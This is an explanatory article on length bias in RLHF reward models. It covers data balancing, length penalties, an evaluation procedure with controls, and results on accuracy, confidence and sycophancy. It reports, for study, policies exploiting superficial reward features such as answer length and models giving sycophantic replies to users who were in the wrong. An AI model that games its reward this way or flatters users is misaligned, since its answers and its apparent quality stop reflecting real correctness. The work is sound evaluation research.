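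Bias substitution means that a remedy changes some other superficial feature without improving quality. A change in either direction counts, so the third row qualifies even though the policy became less confident, which might be welcome. Developers should therefore check which features changed and in which direction, not only whether a result is labeled bias substitution.

The proof covers remedies that edit an existing reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for remedies that change the data and retrain, but they don't prove this separately. The example extends easily to those remedies because it depends only on the rewards before and after the remedy. If balancing changed the reward model as in the example, the same four outcomes would follow.

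Fixed test sets are still useful. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy quality under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy helps identify bad reward models, but models with similar accuracy produced noticeably different policies.

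If the test set's responses come from the starting model, a developer who knows β can weight each response by e^(reward/β) to estimate the trained policy's average length and quality without training it. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy moves towards answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample contains few of them.

Lamparth and colleagues apply their categories to 30 published remedies, and none comes with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without causing another problem. They classify balancing as follows:

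- On Stack, it succeeded, but there may have been side effects that nobody measured.
- On RLCD, it caused either over-correction or harmful bias substitution. Because balancing hardly reduced the correlation with length, they doubt that it simply went too far.
- In Bu and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, it also caused either over-correction or harmful bias substitution.

They place Kim and colleagues' rewritten pairs among the methods closest to a demonstrated success. The policy improved, but no one checked other features.

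These classifications treat the judges' preferences as a measure of quality. That is reasonable for Stack, where the shorter answers won. It is less reasonable for the two failures, where the balanced policy's answers were shorter than its opponent's and the judge may have preferred the longer answers for their length. Checking the answers for correctness would be a better test.

### What a shorter answer can lose

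Length and preference alone can miss serious damage. In the GRPO experiment mentioned earlier, Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. These are averages over four training runs:

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
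| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The multiple-choice test didn't detect the drop in factual accuracy. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed about where they had been before training, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

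Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging. Hedging phrases take up tokens, and earlier studies found that reward models often score confident answers higher. But the experiment used one policy model and one reward model, and the interval around the 41% is 29% to 52%.

Balancing might have the same effect, since it also lowers the reward for longer answers. It is not known whether it does, because none of the 30 remedies in the survey comes with a measurement of the policy's confidence.

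Sycophancy is also worth tracking, because a remedy that favours short answers could make a policy more likely to agree with its users. The researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in the GRPO experiment.

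### A test for the policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a remedy with best-of-n sampling or a short run of policy training, from at least two starting models of different origins. They also recommend reporting the spread of the rewards, along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Adding controls for balanced data gives the following procedure:

1. **Train three reward models.** Use the original data for the first and the balanced data for the second. For the third, use a random subsample of the original data that is the same size as the balanced set. Keep the base model and training settings the same.
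2. **Start with best-of-n sampling.** Draw 64 answers to each of 500 prompts from both starting models. All three reward models can score the same 64,000 answers. For each one, record the average length of the answers it selects, and measure the length-reward correlation separately within each prompt.
3. **Train policies.** Run PPO or GRPO from both starting models against each reward model, with at least three random seeds. Rescale the rewards so that they have the same spread within prompts, or compare the policies when they have moved equally far from the starting model.
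4. **Leave room for long answers.** Set the generation limit well above the usual answer length, and report how many answers reach it.
5. **Measure length and content together.** Use open-ended questions with known answers, ask the policy how confident it is, and check whether it changes correct answers when a user objects. For other prompts, use human judges or a model that played no part in labelling the preference data.

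None of the balancing experiments above included a random subsample as a control. At least two starting models are needed, because the result can depend on whether a model's longer answers are better or worse than its shorter ones.

Best-of-n sampling takes little compute and depends only on how a reward model ranks the answers, so the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. If length and reward are roughly normally distributed across answers to the same prompt, the best of 64 answers will be longer than average by about 2.3 times the correlation between length and reward times the standard deviation of length. With a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a correlation of 0.62 would add about 70 tokens, and a correlation of 0.1 about 12. But best-of-n can only select answers that the starting model already writes, so the third step is needed to show what happens when a policy learns to write longer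 ones.

The correlation between reward and answer length needs to be measured within prompts because pooling over many prompts can mislead. When Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for correcting reward scores, the average pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before.

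The full procedure needs 18 policy runs. Singhal and colleagues used about 32 GPU-hours for each PPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model, so all 18 would take about 576 GPU-hours. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, 500 answers from each of two policies give a margin of error of about 12 tokens on the difference between their average lengths. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty, so a single run of each kind isn't enough.

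A developer can then compare the balanced policy with the one trained on the original data:

| Length of the balanced policy's answers | Correctness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, but the subsample policy's aren't | Same or higher | Balancing removed padding |
| Shorter, but the subsample policy's aren't | Lower | Balancing removed useful content or encouraged another bias |
| Shorter, and so are the subsample policy's | Any | Having less data weakened the reward model |
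| No shorter | Any | Length bias survived, or features that take up space still earn reward |

If correctness falls, the developer should next try partial balancing. If the policy then gives more correct answers than the one trained on the original data, full balancing removed too much of the length imbalance. If no degree of partial balancing helps, length was probably a useful sign of quality on these prompts, and the developer should leave that part of the imbalance in the data.
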